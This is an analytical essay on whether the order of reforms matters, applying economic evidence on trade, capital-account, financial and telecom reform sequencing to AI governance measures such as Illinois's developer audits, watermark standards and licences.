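# Does the Order of AI Governance Measures Matter? Lessons from Reform Sequencing

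## What does it mean for the order of policies to matter?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, which no other American state requires, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the journalist Jacek Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for rigorously auditing an AI company and that few people are qualified to do it.

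Whether Illinois should have waited for a standard is a question of sequencing, which means choosing the order in which to make a set of reforms. This differs from choosing the reforms themselves or their speed. A legislature may know that it wants published safety plans, technical standards and audits, all within five years, and still have to decide which comes first. Development economists have argued over such decisions for about fifty years, and *On the Sequencing of Structural Reforms* (1989) already treats order and speed as separate problems. The two are still related, as Nsouli, Rached and Funke (2002) point out in *The Speed of Adjustment and the Sequencing of Economic Reforms*. If a standard takes three years to write and auditors cannot train until they have it, a government that insists on the standard first has also chosen a slow reform.

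"First" can also mean different things, because a legislature enacts a measure on one date, the measure takes effect on another, and it starts to work on a third. Illinois enacted its audit duty before the standard, but the first audits fall due about eighteen months after enactment, so they may or may not come before the standard in practice. Outcomes depend mostly on when a measure starts to work, though the politics often depends on when it passes.

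### Five ways order can matter

Order matters most clearly when one measure needs the output of another to work. Rules on watermarks, the hidden signals that mark text, sound or images as AI-made, depend on an earlier step in this way. California and the European Union both want marks that resist removal as far as is technically feasible, but neither has set a numerical threshold. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested four industry schemes against everyday edits such as paraphrase, compression and added noise. In text and audio, 9 of 10 unedited samples carried a detectable mark, but only 1 of 20 edited ones did. In images and video, 10 of 10 unedited samples and 19 of 20 edited ones did. The samples were few, though a larger run with 500 outputs per scheme found much the same split. A regulator cannot say which of these schemes complies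 until somebody sets a pass mark on a shared test. Nemecek and colleagues call this the one hard dependency in their plan, in which technical requirements, audits and enforcement otherwise develop together and inform one another.

Many apparent prerequisites are not strictly necessary. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the bill before final passage), the auditor checks whether a developer has followed the safety plan it wrote and published. The auditor can do this without a public standard. The audit will show whether the developer followed its plan, but little about whether the plan was any good. The lack of a standard therefore makes the audit less useful, but not useless.

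A measure may also cause "interim harm", leaving people worse off than before until a companion measure is in place, whereas a measure that lacks a prerequisite merely achieves little. Nemecek and colleagues cite psychological research in which warnings on some misleading headlines made people believe the unmarked ones more. It seems to follow that a duty to label AI-written text, if in force while a simple paraphrase can remove the label, could make unlabelled fakes more credible than having no duty would. Licences carry a similar danger. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance measures, warns that a licensing regime might make regulators overconfident and let firms use their licensed status to promote harmful products that the licence never covered. Economists have seen the same pattern in countries that freed foreign borrowing before they could supervise their banks.

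Order also matters politically, because a measure already in place changes the chance that later measures pass or survive. This effect is called political feedback. In *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, the economist Gérard Roland describes gradual reformers as arranging their steps so that each one builds a constituency for more reform. American AI law may be an example. California and New York required safety plans and incident reports, Illinois then added audits, and the law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that this move from disclosure to verification may be the next phase of regulation. But New York had also passed an audit clause, then dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The order of the three states' laws is not enough to show that the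 earlier ones made the later one possible.

Feedback can be negative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that a mandate relying on technology that does not yet work is unenforceable and erodes regulators' credibility, which presumably makes the next mandate harder to pass. Arguments about order are also political tools. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that while the bill was in committee, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, said nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbour from serving as auditor. Amendments then clarified who may audit, but the industry group TechNet still objected to audits without national standards or certifications. Calling for standards first can be sound advice, but it is also a respectable way to ask for delay, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which is intended.

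Order also matters because governments can learn from earlier measures. A government that collects reports of AI failures for two years before it designs a licence will know more about what goes wrong. The reports are not a prerequisite, because the licence could work without them, but it would probably be worse. The Illinois bill provides for some of this learning by requiring a state agency, from 2029, to publish a yearly account of incidents and any changes to the law it recommends. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* notes that responding to harms lets society adjust its rules but is little consolation to the people harmed in the meantime, and that prevention is worth more where harm is hard to reverse. By that reasoning, learning first suits frequent, modest harms but is a poor approach to catastrophic ones, because the first incident reported might be the catastrophe.

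The last consideration is lead time, the wait between deciding to build something and being able to use it. When lead times differ, the measure that comes into use last may need to start first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* applies this to technical controls on AI chips. It recommends funding research on mechanisms that do not work yet, but not legislating as if they did. It also recommends starting international work now on chip registries and on computing providers' checks on their customers, because later, more ambitious mechanisms will need those institutions. For watermarks, Nemecek and colleagues think standards bodies could designate provisional benchmarks within a year, while enforcement in high-risk areas would take two to four years.

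A legal duty can shorten a lead time by creating customers. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and so have a financial interest in such audits, take this view of the Illinois audit in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026). They concede that the profession the statute describes does not exist, but they consider this normal. They say the same sequence always occurs: a technology arrives, somebody learns to measure it, a profession forms around the measurement, and only then does the market trust the result. Yet in one of their own examples, the American securities legislation of 1933 and 1934, the law came early and, by their account, built a profession of auditors around the companies it covered.

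### A two-period test

A little arithmetic makes these claims easier to compare. Take two measures, A and B, and a government that can adopt only one of them now. Alone, A is worth vA per period and B is worth vB. Together they are worth vAB per period. If the government adopts A in the first period, B follows in the second with probability qA. If it adopts B first, A follows with probability qB. Over two periods the expected values are:

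- A first: vA + qA·vAB + (1 − qA)·vA
- B first: vB + qB·vAB + (1 − qB)·vB

Order is irrelevant when vA = vB and qA = qB, because the two lines are then identical. (They can also come out equal by coincidence.)

An example with invented numbers shows how order can matter. Let A be a technical standard for safety tests, worth 1 alone because careful developers will use it. Let B be a duty to hold a safety certificate, worth −1 alone because certificates with no standard behind them give buyers false confidence. Together they are worth 5. If each measure has an even chance of following the other, A first yields 1 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 4.0, and B first yields −1 + 2.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The technical advice, to set the standard before requiring the certificate, therefore does much better in this example.

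Now suppose that only the politics change. Legislators feel they have dealt with the problem once a standard exists, so the certificate follows with a probability of only 0.3. Developers lobby hard for a clear standard once they need certificates, so the standard follows with a probability of 0.9. Putting A first is now worth 1 + 1.5 + 0.7 = 3.2, while putting B first is worth −1 + 4.5 − 0.1 = 3.4. B first has become slightly better, even though it does harm in the first period.

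When qA and qB are equal, the advantage of A first reduces to (2 − q)·(vA − vB), which does not depend on vAB. So even if two measures are strong complements, meaning that each is worth more with the other in place, that fact alone gives no reason to start with either. The government should instead start with the one that is worth more on its own. If the two are worth the same on their own, and the pair is worth more than either, the government should start with whichever is more likely to lead to the other.

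With the invented values, A first is worth 2 + 4qA and B first is worth −2 + 6qB. If the certificate has at least an even chance of following the standard, A first is worth at least 4, which is the most B first can be worth even if the standard is certain to follow. Politics therefore reverses the technical order only if the certificate has a less than even chance of following the standard and the standard is likely to follow the certificate. A longer future makes reversal easier, because the interim harm happens once while the benefits of having both measures continue. If the second period lasts twice as long, with qA at 0.3 and qB at 0.9, A first is worth 5.4 and B first is worth 7.8.

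The test accounts for prerequisites and interim harm through vA and vB, and for political feedback through the two chances. Learning would need an extra term, because a certificate designed after some experience with the standard could be worth more than one designed before. A long lead time lowers the chance that the second measure is working by the second period, whatever legislators want. The test also assumes that the first measure survives, but a certificate scheme that embarrasses its sponsors may not. And it leaves out adopting both at once, which would be worth 10 on these numbers, more than either order. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI rules, so the test can only show which disagreements would change the answer.

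### The measures, and what has been written about their order

Governments and researchers discuss perhaps nine main types of measure for AI. The right-hand column below is largely inference from what each measure does.

| Measure | What it does | What it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Obliges developers to publish safety plans and test results | A definition of who must publish, and a penalty for false statements |
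| Incident reporting | Obliges developers to tell an agency about serious failures | A definition of an incident, and staff who can interpret reports |
| Pre-deployment testing | Looks for dangerous abilities before a model's release | Reliable tests and access to the model |
| Technical standard | States in checkable terms what counts as adequate practice | Research on what works, and a body to write it down |
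| Independent audit | Has an outsider verify a developer's claims and practices | Criteria, competent auditors and access to confidential material |
| Licence | Forbids training or release without official approval | Evidence good enough to justify a refusal, and an agency able to refuse |
| Liability | Makes developers pay for harm they cause | Courts able to trace the harm, and a notion of reasonable care |
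| Chip controls | Limit who can obtain or use AI chips, sometimes through features in the chip | Records of where chips are, checks on customers and, for some versions, new hardware |
| International agreement | Commits states to common limits | Verification, meaning checks on compliance that do not rely on trust |

Disclosure and incident reporting appear to depend least on other measures, while audits and licences depend on several. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) similarly treats standardised information as the foundation for market-based governance through insurance, auditing and procurement rules. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A measure that depends little on others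 may also be the wrong one to start with. In the two-period test, a measure that works well on its own can still be the worse first choice if it uses up the political will for the next.

Little work explicitly addresses the order of AI measures, and some of it only asserts that order matters. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, writes that "policy sequencing matters" because early interventions can lock systems into paths that later regulation struggles to correct. That is plausible, but Paz recommends no particular order. Brundage and colleagues are far more concrete about what auditing requires, including an accreditation programme and a body to oversee the auditors, but their summary lists eight next steps without saying which must come before others. Nemecek and colleagues are a rare exception because they name a first mover and give rough dates, but they cover only one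 narrow technology.

Economists have used models to work out an order for reforms. *The interaction and sequencing of policy reforms* (2016) identifies which reforms strengthen or weaken one another and concludes that a country should lower trade barriers before it improves contract enforcement. But *Sequencing of Financial Sector Reforms* (1994), a review from the International Monetary Fund, found only a few principles valid for all countries.

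## What happened when countries opened their economies in different orders?

The best-known rule about the order of economic reforms is that a developing country should open its trade before its capital account, which covers cross-border loans and investment. The Stanford economist Ronald McKinnon argued for this order in 1973. Edwards (1984) reviewed the case for it in *The Order of Liberalization of the Current and Capital Accounts*, just after Argentina, Chile and Uruguay had tried different orders and all fallen into deep recession. Researchers can therefore compare a theory of sequencing with what happened, which is rarely possible.

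### The case for opening trade first

If a government lets capital move freely while holding interest rates down, savers will send their money abroad. Most writers therefore wanted governments to free interest rates before opening the capital account. But a government that covers its deficit by printing money needs banks to hold large reserves and pay depositors little, so it has to control its deficit before it can free the banks. Edwards found general agreement on this order, but when to open trade was more disputed.

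Once the government has freed interest rates, they will probably be higher than rates abroad, and money will flow in. The inflow raises domestic prices under a fixed exchange rate and strengthens the currency under a floating one. Either way, exporters' costs rise relative to those of foreign competitors. Trade reform needs a cheaper currency, which helps export industries grow and hire the workers who leave protected industries as tariffs fall. If the government opens the economy to trade and foreign capital at the same time, the inflow hurts exporters just when they should be expanding. It also hurts them abruptly, because money moves much faster than industries can adjust.

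Edwards uses a simple equation to show why the first rush of money is likely to be larger than the country can sustain. Let D\* be the foreign debt that residents want to have and D the debt they already have. Each year they try to borrow a fraction θ of the difference, but the government sets a cap:

inflow = the smaller of θ(D\* − D) and the cap

While the cap binds, the gap between wanted and actual debt grows. When the government lifts the cap, borrowing jumps to θ times the accumulated gap and then tapers off. In a hypothetical example, if residents want debts of 50, owe 10 and close a quarter of the gap each year (θ = 0.25), they borrow 10 in the first year, 7.5 in the second and 5.6 in the third. The currency rises when borrowing surges and has to fall again as borrowing slows. If the exchange rate is fixed and wages cannot fall, unemployment rises instead. Meanwhile, the temporarily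 high exchange rate will have forced some exporters to close.

McKinnon also worried that capital would go into wasteful projects that tariffs had made profitable. In another invented example, a tariff lets a factory charge 150 for a product that the country could import for 100. An investor borrows abroad to build the factory, pays 80 to the foreign lender and 40 for labour, and makes a profit of 30. The country has spent 120 to make something worth 100, so it has lost 20. The investor gains 30, but the government loses the 50 in tariff revenue that it would have collected on the import.

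Edwards's own model limits this second argument. Foreign borrowing can make the country poorer if it pays for investment in protected industries, but not if it pays for consumption by people willing to pay more than the world interest rate to have money now. Opening trade first is less dangerous in theory. Lower tariffs could do harm through a closed capital account only if they reduced the demand for foreign loans, and Edwards thinks they are more likely to increase it, since people will want to buy more imports.

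Banks make these problems worse. *Openness and Domestic Financial Liberalization* (Hauner and Prati, 2008) summarises McKinnon's concern that a distorted banking system will misallocate the money it borrows abroad, and that poor supervision encourages it to gamble. Edwards adds that governments in Latin America took over private foreign debts. Borrowers who expect the government to rescue them have reason to borrow too much, even when no prices in the economy are distorted.

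Some economists argued that when tariff cuts put people out of work, cheap foreign loans could help industries adjust and make the reform easier to bear politically. McKinnon disagreed and wanted reforming countries to "deliberately avoid an unusual or extraordinary injection of foreign capital", because the inflow would be temporary and would mislead businesses about which activities had a future. Edwards asked why businesses would fail to notice that the inflow was temporary if the government could see it. In Edwards's view, foreign money can ease the change if people believe the reform will last, but if they expect tariffs to return, the owners of protected factories will borrow to keep running at a loss or to lobby against the reform.

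Edwards concludes that there is a "strong presumption" in favour of opening trade first, though no theorem establishes the right order. In a textbook economy without frictions, the government should open everything at once.

### Argentina, Chile and Uruguay

The three countries of South America's Southern Cone began to open their economies in the 1970s, while trying to stop inflation that had reached as much as 500% a year. Argentina and Uruguay opened their capital accounts first. Chile opened trade first. It partly opened its capital account in 1979 and 1980, only after cutting tariffs to its target of 10%. McKinnon wrote in 1982 that Chile should serve as "a norm or standard of reference", but Chilean output fell by 15% that year.

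According to Edwards, the government made its main mistake in June 1979, when it fixed the peso to the dollar while wages still rose automatically with past inflation. Large capital inflows followed in 1980 and 1981, and much of the money went into construction. The peso rose by almost 30% in real terms, which badly hurt exporters and firms competing with imports. The economist Arnold Harberger calculated that the inflows could account for a rise of up to 25%. People then began to expect a devaluation, which drove up interest rates. The world recession and lower prices for Chile's exports added to the damage, and the government was slow to respond.

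The inflow therefore affected Chile roughly as McKinnon had predicted, even though the country had opened to trade first. A defender of the rule could say that Chile opened to capital almost as soon as it had finished cutting tariffs, before its new export industries were well established. That is a fair reading of McKinnon, who wanted tight controls on inflows throughout the transition, but it makes the rule harder to refute, because nobody had said how many years a country should wait.

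In Argentina, the government announced the exchange rate in advance while running a very large deficit. Businesses knew that the two policies could not both last. Edwards reports that this lack of credibility led them to put foreign money into the wrong industries, which is what one would expect if they thought the tariffs would return.

The three countries' shared outcome is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because their reforms differed in more than order. *Lessons from the Southern Cone Policy Reforms*, a World Bank article, finds that Argentina and Uruguay did little to liberalise trade, so they are better described as opening to capital without opening to trade. According to *Neoconservative Economic Experiments in the Southern Cone*, privatisation and a smaller role for the state were more integral to Chile's programme than to the other two. All three countries then met the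 same world recession. Their experience shows at most that opening trade first did not protect a country that also fixed its currency at a bad moment.

### Lal's dissent

In 1982 the economist Deepak Lal drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concern about exchange rates. Lal agreed that the exchange rate could determine whether a trade reform succeeded, and for that reason did not want governments to manage it. In plenty of cases, Lal argued, including Argentina, officials had set the rate badly and the trade reform had collapsed. Lal therefore recommended that governments start by letting the currency float and allowing people to exchange it freely, which means opening the capital account before trade.

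McKinnon and Lal disagreed mostly about how governments would behave. McKinnon's order requires officials to keep capital out for years, hold the exchange rate at a sensible level and then judge when the country is ready. Lal doubted that they would. In the two-period test, Lal disputed the chance that the trade reform would survive, not the value of the reforms.

Chile's experience supports Lal's diagnosis better than Lal's remedy. The 1979 peg was the kind of official mistake Lal feared, and it came in the country that had followed McKinnon's order most closely. A floating peso could have fallen when the inflow faded, without wages having to fall. But it would also have risen during the inflow, and Edwards objects that Lal never explains how to deal with this. Lal also didn't say how far ahead of trade the capital account should open, or what institutions a developing country needs for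 a floating rate to work. Nor does floating the currency solve the problem of factories that are profitable only because of a tariff.

Lal's point applies more widely, though, because anyone who recommends an order assumes that somebody will manage the period between the first reform and the second. An order that is best under capable management could be worse than a cruder one under the officials a country has.

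### What the cross-country evidence shows

The broadest test of the theory is the IMF's *Structural Reforms and Economic Performance in Advanced and Developing Countries* (2008). IMF staff scored 91 countries from zero to one on how open they were in several areas, and compared orders of reform in up to 88 of them. For each of three pairs of reforms, they estimated how growth in income per person depended on each reform, on the two in combination, and on which was further along.

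| Pair (first reform ahead of second) | Sequencing coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ahead of capital account | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| Trade ahead of domestic finance | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Domestic finance ahead of capital account | 0.052 | 0.046 |

Only the coefficient for trade and the capital account is clearly different from zero. The staff estimate that opening trade first added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth over 15 years, compared with the reverse order. It also did better than opening both together. For the other pairs, the estimates are too imprecise to rank the orders. Over 15 years, the extra growth leaves a country about 5% richer, which makes this a modest but useful result for McKinnon and Edwards.

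The strength of this evidence depends on how the staff measured order. Instead of recording the dates of reforms, they ranked each country in each year on both reforms, took the difference between the two ranks, and multiplied it by the product of the two openness scores. The resulting term is positive if the country ranks higher on trade than on capital, negative if it ranks lower, and zero if the ranks are equal, whichever it opened first. The term therefore measures which reform is ahead at the time, and does not capture any lasting damage from having used the wrong order.

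In the same regression, going from fully closed to fully open adds 2.6 points to annual growth for trade and 5.8 points for the capital account, before the combined effects. Suppose one country scores 0.8 on trade and 0.4 on capital, and another has the reverse. If ranks match scores, the sequencing term gives the first country about 1.1 points more growth, but the direct effects give the second about 1.3 points more, so the two roughly cancel. With scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the first country comes out ahead by about half a point. By this arithmetic, which uses the published coefficients but is not in the study, having trade ahead is better for growth only in countries that are already fairly open on both.

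Another coefficient, which the IMF staff call reform complementarity, fits McKinnon's theory poorly. He argued that foreign capital does harm behind tariffs and good without them, which implies a positive coefficient for trade and capital. The estimate is −0.051, with a standard error of 0.020. Each reform appears to add less when the other is in place, so the two look like substitutes. The capital account also has a positive estimated effect on growth in a country with a trade score of zero, where both the combined term and the sequencing term vanish and where McKinnon expected the most damage.

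Countries that are open on both counts may grow more slowly because they have already made the easy gains, rather than because of how the reforms interact. The regression is also a poor guide to economies completely closed to trade, since there are few of them. Still, the study linked opening to trade first with faster growth without finding the mechanism that was supposed to explain the link.

The evidence on stability fits the theory much better. The staff sorted countries by how far they had freed domestic finance and the capital account, then compared how much growth varied from year to year and how often foreign lending came to a sudden stop. The top and bottom groups each hold a quarter of the observations.

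| Domestic finance | Capital account | Output volatility (percentage points) | Sudden stops (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberalised | Open | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Liberalised | Closed | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Repressed | Open | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| Repressed | Closed | 4.6 | 4.7 |

An open capital account was associated with far more volatility and more sudden stops in countries where domestic finance was repressed, but slightly less of both where it was liberalised. This is what one would expect if the harm came from opening to foreign money while domestic banks were bad. It also looks like interim harm, since countries that had made neither reform were more stable than those that had only opened their capital accounts.

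"Liberalised" is a slightly misleading label, however. The staff's score for domestic finance rises when a government removes interest-rate controls, but also when it supervises banks well. A stable country with a high score may owe its stability to free markets, good supervision or both, and the advice would differ in each case. Whether supervision came first in the countries that did well is a separate question.

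### Who chooses which order

Nobody assigned the orders at random, which weakens all these comparisons. A government that opens trade first may also be better at running its budget or less beholden to protected industries, and its economy might have grown faster under any order. The IMF regressions control for permanent differences between countries, global trends, income, export prices, education and democracy, but they cannot rule out that economic management improved at about the time trade opened. Causation could also run backwards. A country in trouble might open to foreign lenders because it needs the money and keep its tariffs because its industries are failing. Its slow growth would then look in the data like a result of the wrong order.

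Governments tend to open trade first. Hauner and Prati found that trade liberalisation helps to predict both domestic financial reform and the opening of the capital account up to five years later. This may be because governments took McKinnon's advice, or because opening trade changed the politics, as the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales had argued in 2003. They argued that established firms oppose financial reform because it would fund new competitors, and that foreign competition weakens this opposition. If so, part of the advantage of opening trade first may be that it makes later reform politically easier. But Rajan and Zingales thought that the capital account also had to open before domestic finance would be reformed, which is the reverse of McKinnon's order. Hauner and Prati could not confirm either view.

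South Korea and Thailand show that the order of financial reforms does not by itself determine whether a country avoids a crisis. South Korea spent years freeing domestic finance and kept its capital account fairly closed until 1990, much as McKinnon advised. Thailand opened its capital account quickly in the late 1980s and carried out most of its domestic reform afterwards. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 hit both. A sceptic could say that this repeats the experience of the Southern Cone, where countries reformed in opposite orders with the same result.

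*The OECD Experience with Capital Account Liberalization* (Griffith-Jones, Gottschalk and Cirera, 2003) suggests that the pace of opening might also have mattered. Most of the older members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, opened their capital accounts over 25 years or more. They began with long-term investment, such as foreign-owned factories, and left short-term lending until late. The OECD's code on capital movements did not cover most short-term transactions until 1989, and it let countries such as Greece, Portugal and Turkey postpone their obligations for decades. Mexico, South Korea and the Czech Republic joined in the 1990s under pressure to catch up quickly, and all three had financial crises that decade, with Mexico's coming in 1994, the year it joined.

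This suggests that the order of steps within the capital account matters, and that banks and regulators need time to learn. But speed alone cannot explain the outcomes either. Britain abolished nearly all its capital controls in 1979, and Japan did so in 1980. Both were rich countries with long-established financial systems, which may be why they could safely move so fast.

### From a queue of reforms to pairs

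In 1991, during the debate over how to reform the Soviet economy, Stanford University News Service reported McKinnon's view that a country leaving central planning must limit government spending, create a proper tax service and establish a domestic credit market before liberalising further. McKinnon complained that reformers who did not understand the old financial controls wanted to "take an ax to those controls" without replacing them.

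That complaint is close to the principle that IMF advisers later put at the centre of their guidance. *Sequencing Financial Sector Reforms*, a chapter in the IMF's handbook for assessing financial systems, tells governments to match each step that opens a market with a step that controls the risks the market brings. A government that lets companies issue bonds, for instance, should introduce disclosure rules and supervision at the same time. The chapter still ranks markets by how complicated their risks are, with short-term money markets and central bank reforms early, government bonds next, and derivatives late. For foreign capital, it recommends direct investment first and, often, long-term debt before short-term debt. But at every stage it tells governments to carry out a "critical mass" of linked measures together, so it mostly orders bundles of reforms rather than single ones.

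The handbook also recommends starting early on reforms with long lead times, such as bankruptcy law, creditors' rights, accounting standards and bank supervision. A government following this advice could still open its markets before supervision was complete, as long as supervision was strong enough for the risks of that stage. This rule is more practical than "institutions first", but somebody has to judge what is strong enough. The handbook cites South Korea and Thailand as countries where banks and companies failed, in hindsight, to manage the risks of foreign borrowing.

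Other principles on the list are looser, such as taking account of politics, the soundness of firms and how well existing capital controls work. These are sensible, but a government could use them to justify almost any timetable. The handbook acknowledges that most countries will already be partway through several reforms, in an order that doesn't match any model sequence, and it offers its principles as a way to choose what to do next.

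The same two principles probably transfer to AI rules more easily than the trade-first rule, since they do not depend on tariffs or exchange rates. A government that permits a risky use of AI could begin monitoring it on the same day, and start training inspectors well before it needs them. This is an inference from the economics, since the IMF's advice concerns only finance, and the crises it draws on came from sudden movements of money, which have no obvious counterpart in AI.

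The IMF has since become more cautious about where the sequence should end. In 2012 it adopted an official view that full freedom of capital movement is not the right goal for every country at all times, and in 2022 it accepted that some countries may restrict inflows before a surge begins. It still advises countries to build up their financial systems and supervision before opening fully to foreign capital, but they may now stop partway.

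## Do institutions have to come first?

In the IMF's data, among countries with open capital accounts, growth was most volatile where domestic finance was still repressed. Findings like this support a general rule that governments should build the institution that will regulate an activity before they free the activity. Under this rule, a government that owns the telephone company would set up a regulator with power over prices and network access before selling the company or admitting competitors.

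Wallsten (2002) recounts in *Does sequencing matter?* that Western advisers in the early 1990s encouraged Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union to privatise quickly, assuming that market institutions would develop once firms had private owners. The later view was that institutions should come first.

The first argument for the newer view is that an unregulated private monopoly can charge more and supply less than the state company it replaced. Its owners will lobby to keep competitors out, and governments sometimes promise the buyer several years without competition to attract private capital. A regulator created later has to take these privileges away from a company with the money and motive to resist. Investors also have a reason to want the regulator first. They cannot move a power station abroad if the next government lowers the price it can charge for electricity, so they will pay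 less or build less if they do not know the rules.

People who say "institutions first" may mean that countries do better on average when they build institutions before freeing an activity, or that freeing an activity fails without a regulator in place. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first, weaker claim.

### Telephones and power stations

Wallsten tested the rule on telecommunications data from 197 countries between 1985 and 1999. Countries that set up a separate regulator before privatising had more investment, more fixed lines and more mobile subscribers than those that did not. Investors also paid more for telephone companies in these countries. This may be because buyers demand a discount when the rules are unclear, though they would presumably also pay more in a better-run country. The result fits an earlier study of 30 African and Latin American countries. *An Empirical Analysis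 of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets* (Wallsten 1999) found that privatisation alone was associated with fewer lines, while privatisation with an independent regulator was associated with more connection capacity.

The main test for electricity is Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick's *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries* (2004), which uses data from 1985 to 2001 on 25 developing countries that had privatised some of their power generation. It compares each country with itself over time, allowing for changes in income, urbanisation, industry and economic freedom. Regulators, privatisation and competition had no clear effect individually, but their order did seem to matter. The table converts the published coefficients into percentages.

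| Outcome | Regulator before privatisation | Competition before privatisation |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated per person | +6.4% | +6.0% |
| Generating capacity per person | +4.5% | +4.7% |
| Output per unit of capacity | +4.1% (not significant) | +5.0% |
| Output per worker | −18% (not significant) | −18% (not significant) |

The two significant estimates for regulators meet the usual 5% threshold, while those for competition meet only the looser 10% one. The figures for output per worker mean little, because the employment data include workers in power transmission and distribution and, in some countries, the water industry. The other estimates suggest a useful but modest gain.

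The dates of the reforms make it doubtful that their order produced this gain. Eight of the 25 countries clearly had a regulator before they privatised, and six of those are in South America. About ten have no regulator in the data. Only India, Kazakhstan and Pakistan privatised first and created a regulator in a later year, and India and Pakistan waited one year. The study therefore mostly compares privatising with a regulator to privatising without one. It may show that the two reforms are complements, but under the two-period test that is no reason to start with either. Countries that introduced competition early also tended to have early regulators, so the data can hardly separate the effect of competition from the effect of a regulator.

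A telecommunications study by Fink and colleagues (2002), summarised by Zhang and colleagues, is closer to a test of order. It found that countries that privatised first and admitted competitors later had fewer telephone lines per person than countries that did both at once. Both groups ended up with the same two reforms, so it is harder to attribute the difference to a missing reform. The result also fits the idea that an established private monopoly is hard to dislodge. But the study concerns competition, and a government can admit competitors without having a good regulator.

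### Which countries build regulators early?

These comparisons have the same selection problem as the IMF's, because governments chose their own order. Suppose a regulator makes no difference. Ten countries have capable governments and raise their electricity output by 10% after privatising, while ten others raise it by only 2%. If eight of the capable governments and two of the others build a regulator first, output rises by an average of 8.4% in the regulator-first group and 3.6% in the rest. A researcher would find a gap of nearly five percentage points, about the size of the effects in the table, and might credit the regulator.

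As in the IMF's study, comparing each country with itself does not help if a government becomes more competent at about the time it reforms. The state of the industry may matter too. Zhang and colleagues point out that governments may sell their worst power companies quickly to be rid of them, but have time to build a regulator first when the companies are better. Wallsten raised the same possibility for telephone companies.

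Gasmi and Recuero Virto (2009) found signs of such selection in *The Determinants and Impact of Telecommunications Reforms in Developing Countries*, which covers 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. Countries where institutional risk was rising and public money was getting tighter were less likely to create a separate regulator. Growth of the telephone network and the creation of a regulator each helped to predict the other. In their estimates, a separate regulator had either no clear effect on the number of fixed lines or a negative one. They did not test the order of regulation and privatisation, so their results do not refute Wallsten. But part of the benefit that other studies credit to regulators may come from the characteristics of the countries that create them.

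In *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017) studied 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010. They tried to remove the problem by predicting each country's reforms from its level of democracy, legal tradition, income from natural resources and year of independence, then relating telephone services to the predicted reforms instead of the actual ones. This works only if those characteristics affect telephone services solely through the reforms, which is hard to believe of democracy or oil wealth.

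In this study, creating a regulator before privatising was associated with more fixed lines, but also with more expensive calls and more faults. The estimate for fixed lines is significant only at the 10% level, and its size is not credible, because a coefficient of 5.3 on a logarithmic scale would mean about 200 times as many lines. A simpler regression on the same data gives 0.65, which exactly offsets the estimated loss of lines from privatisation, so an early regulator would prevent that loss but add no further lines. The comparison group is also unusual, since only Bahrain, Qatar, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates privatised before creating a regulator, and three of those are rich Gulf states.

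Creating a regulator before admitting competitors was associated with fewer fixed lines, lower productivity and higher call prices. Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli attribute the higher prices to tariff rebalancing, which ends the cross-subsidies that had kept fixed-line calls cheap. They attribute the lower productivity to capture, in which the regulated company comes to control its regulator. An agency without enough money or expertise has to rely on information from the company, which is often state-owned and run by political appointees. The 2017 version of their study found that this order had no effect on mobile access or prices, but *Do reform sequences affect the telecommunications sector?*, their summary of the version published in 2018, calls an early regulator essential, "especially in the case of the mobile phone segment".

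The evidence for putting the regulator first is therefore better for privatisation than for competition, and weaker than the number of studies suggests.

### Institutions that came afterwards

Even if building institutions first is a sound rule, it is of little use if governments almost never do so while the activity is still tightly controlled. Kaminsky and Schmukler (2008) raise this possibility in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain*. They dated the steps that 28 economies, half of them emerging markets, took to free their banks, stock markets and capital accounts between 1973 and 2005, and then measured the booms and crashes in share prices.

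In emerging markets, booms and crashes were both about 35% larger in the first four years after liberalisation began than under controls. From the fifth year, booms were about 20% smaller than under controls, and crashes were back to their former size. In mature markets, crashes did not grow even at first. The order in which a country freed its markets generally made little difference, but crashes almost doubled in emerging markets that opened the capital account first.

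Kaminsky and Schmukler then checked when institutions improved. In emerging markets, a standard index of law and order had risen before liberalisation began in only 18% of cases. By the time liberalisation was complete, about five and a half years later on average, it had risen in 64%. The share of cases in which the authorities had begun to prosecute insider trading rose from 11% to 44%. Kaminsky and Schmukler conclude that liberalisation prompts reform. Investors who can take their money abroad put pressure on governments, and companies that list their shares on foreign exchanges must meet stricter disclosure rules. Large firms that can raise money abroad also have less reason to oppose financial reform at home.

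The timing is clear, but it is weak evidence that liberalisation caused the improvement. The share of countries that have ever made a reform will usually rise over five years, whatever else happens. The calm later period also includes only countries that kept their markets open. Many emerging economies brought back controls after the 1982 debt crisis, so the countries where liberalisation went worst tended to drop out of the long-run figures. Better law and order was associated with booms that were milder by about 17 percentage points, but its effect on crashes was small and imprecisely estimated. Laws against insider trading had no visible effect, whether or not anyone enforced them.

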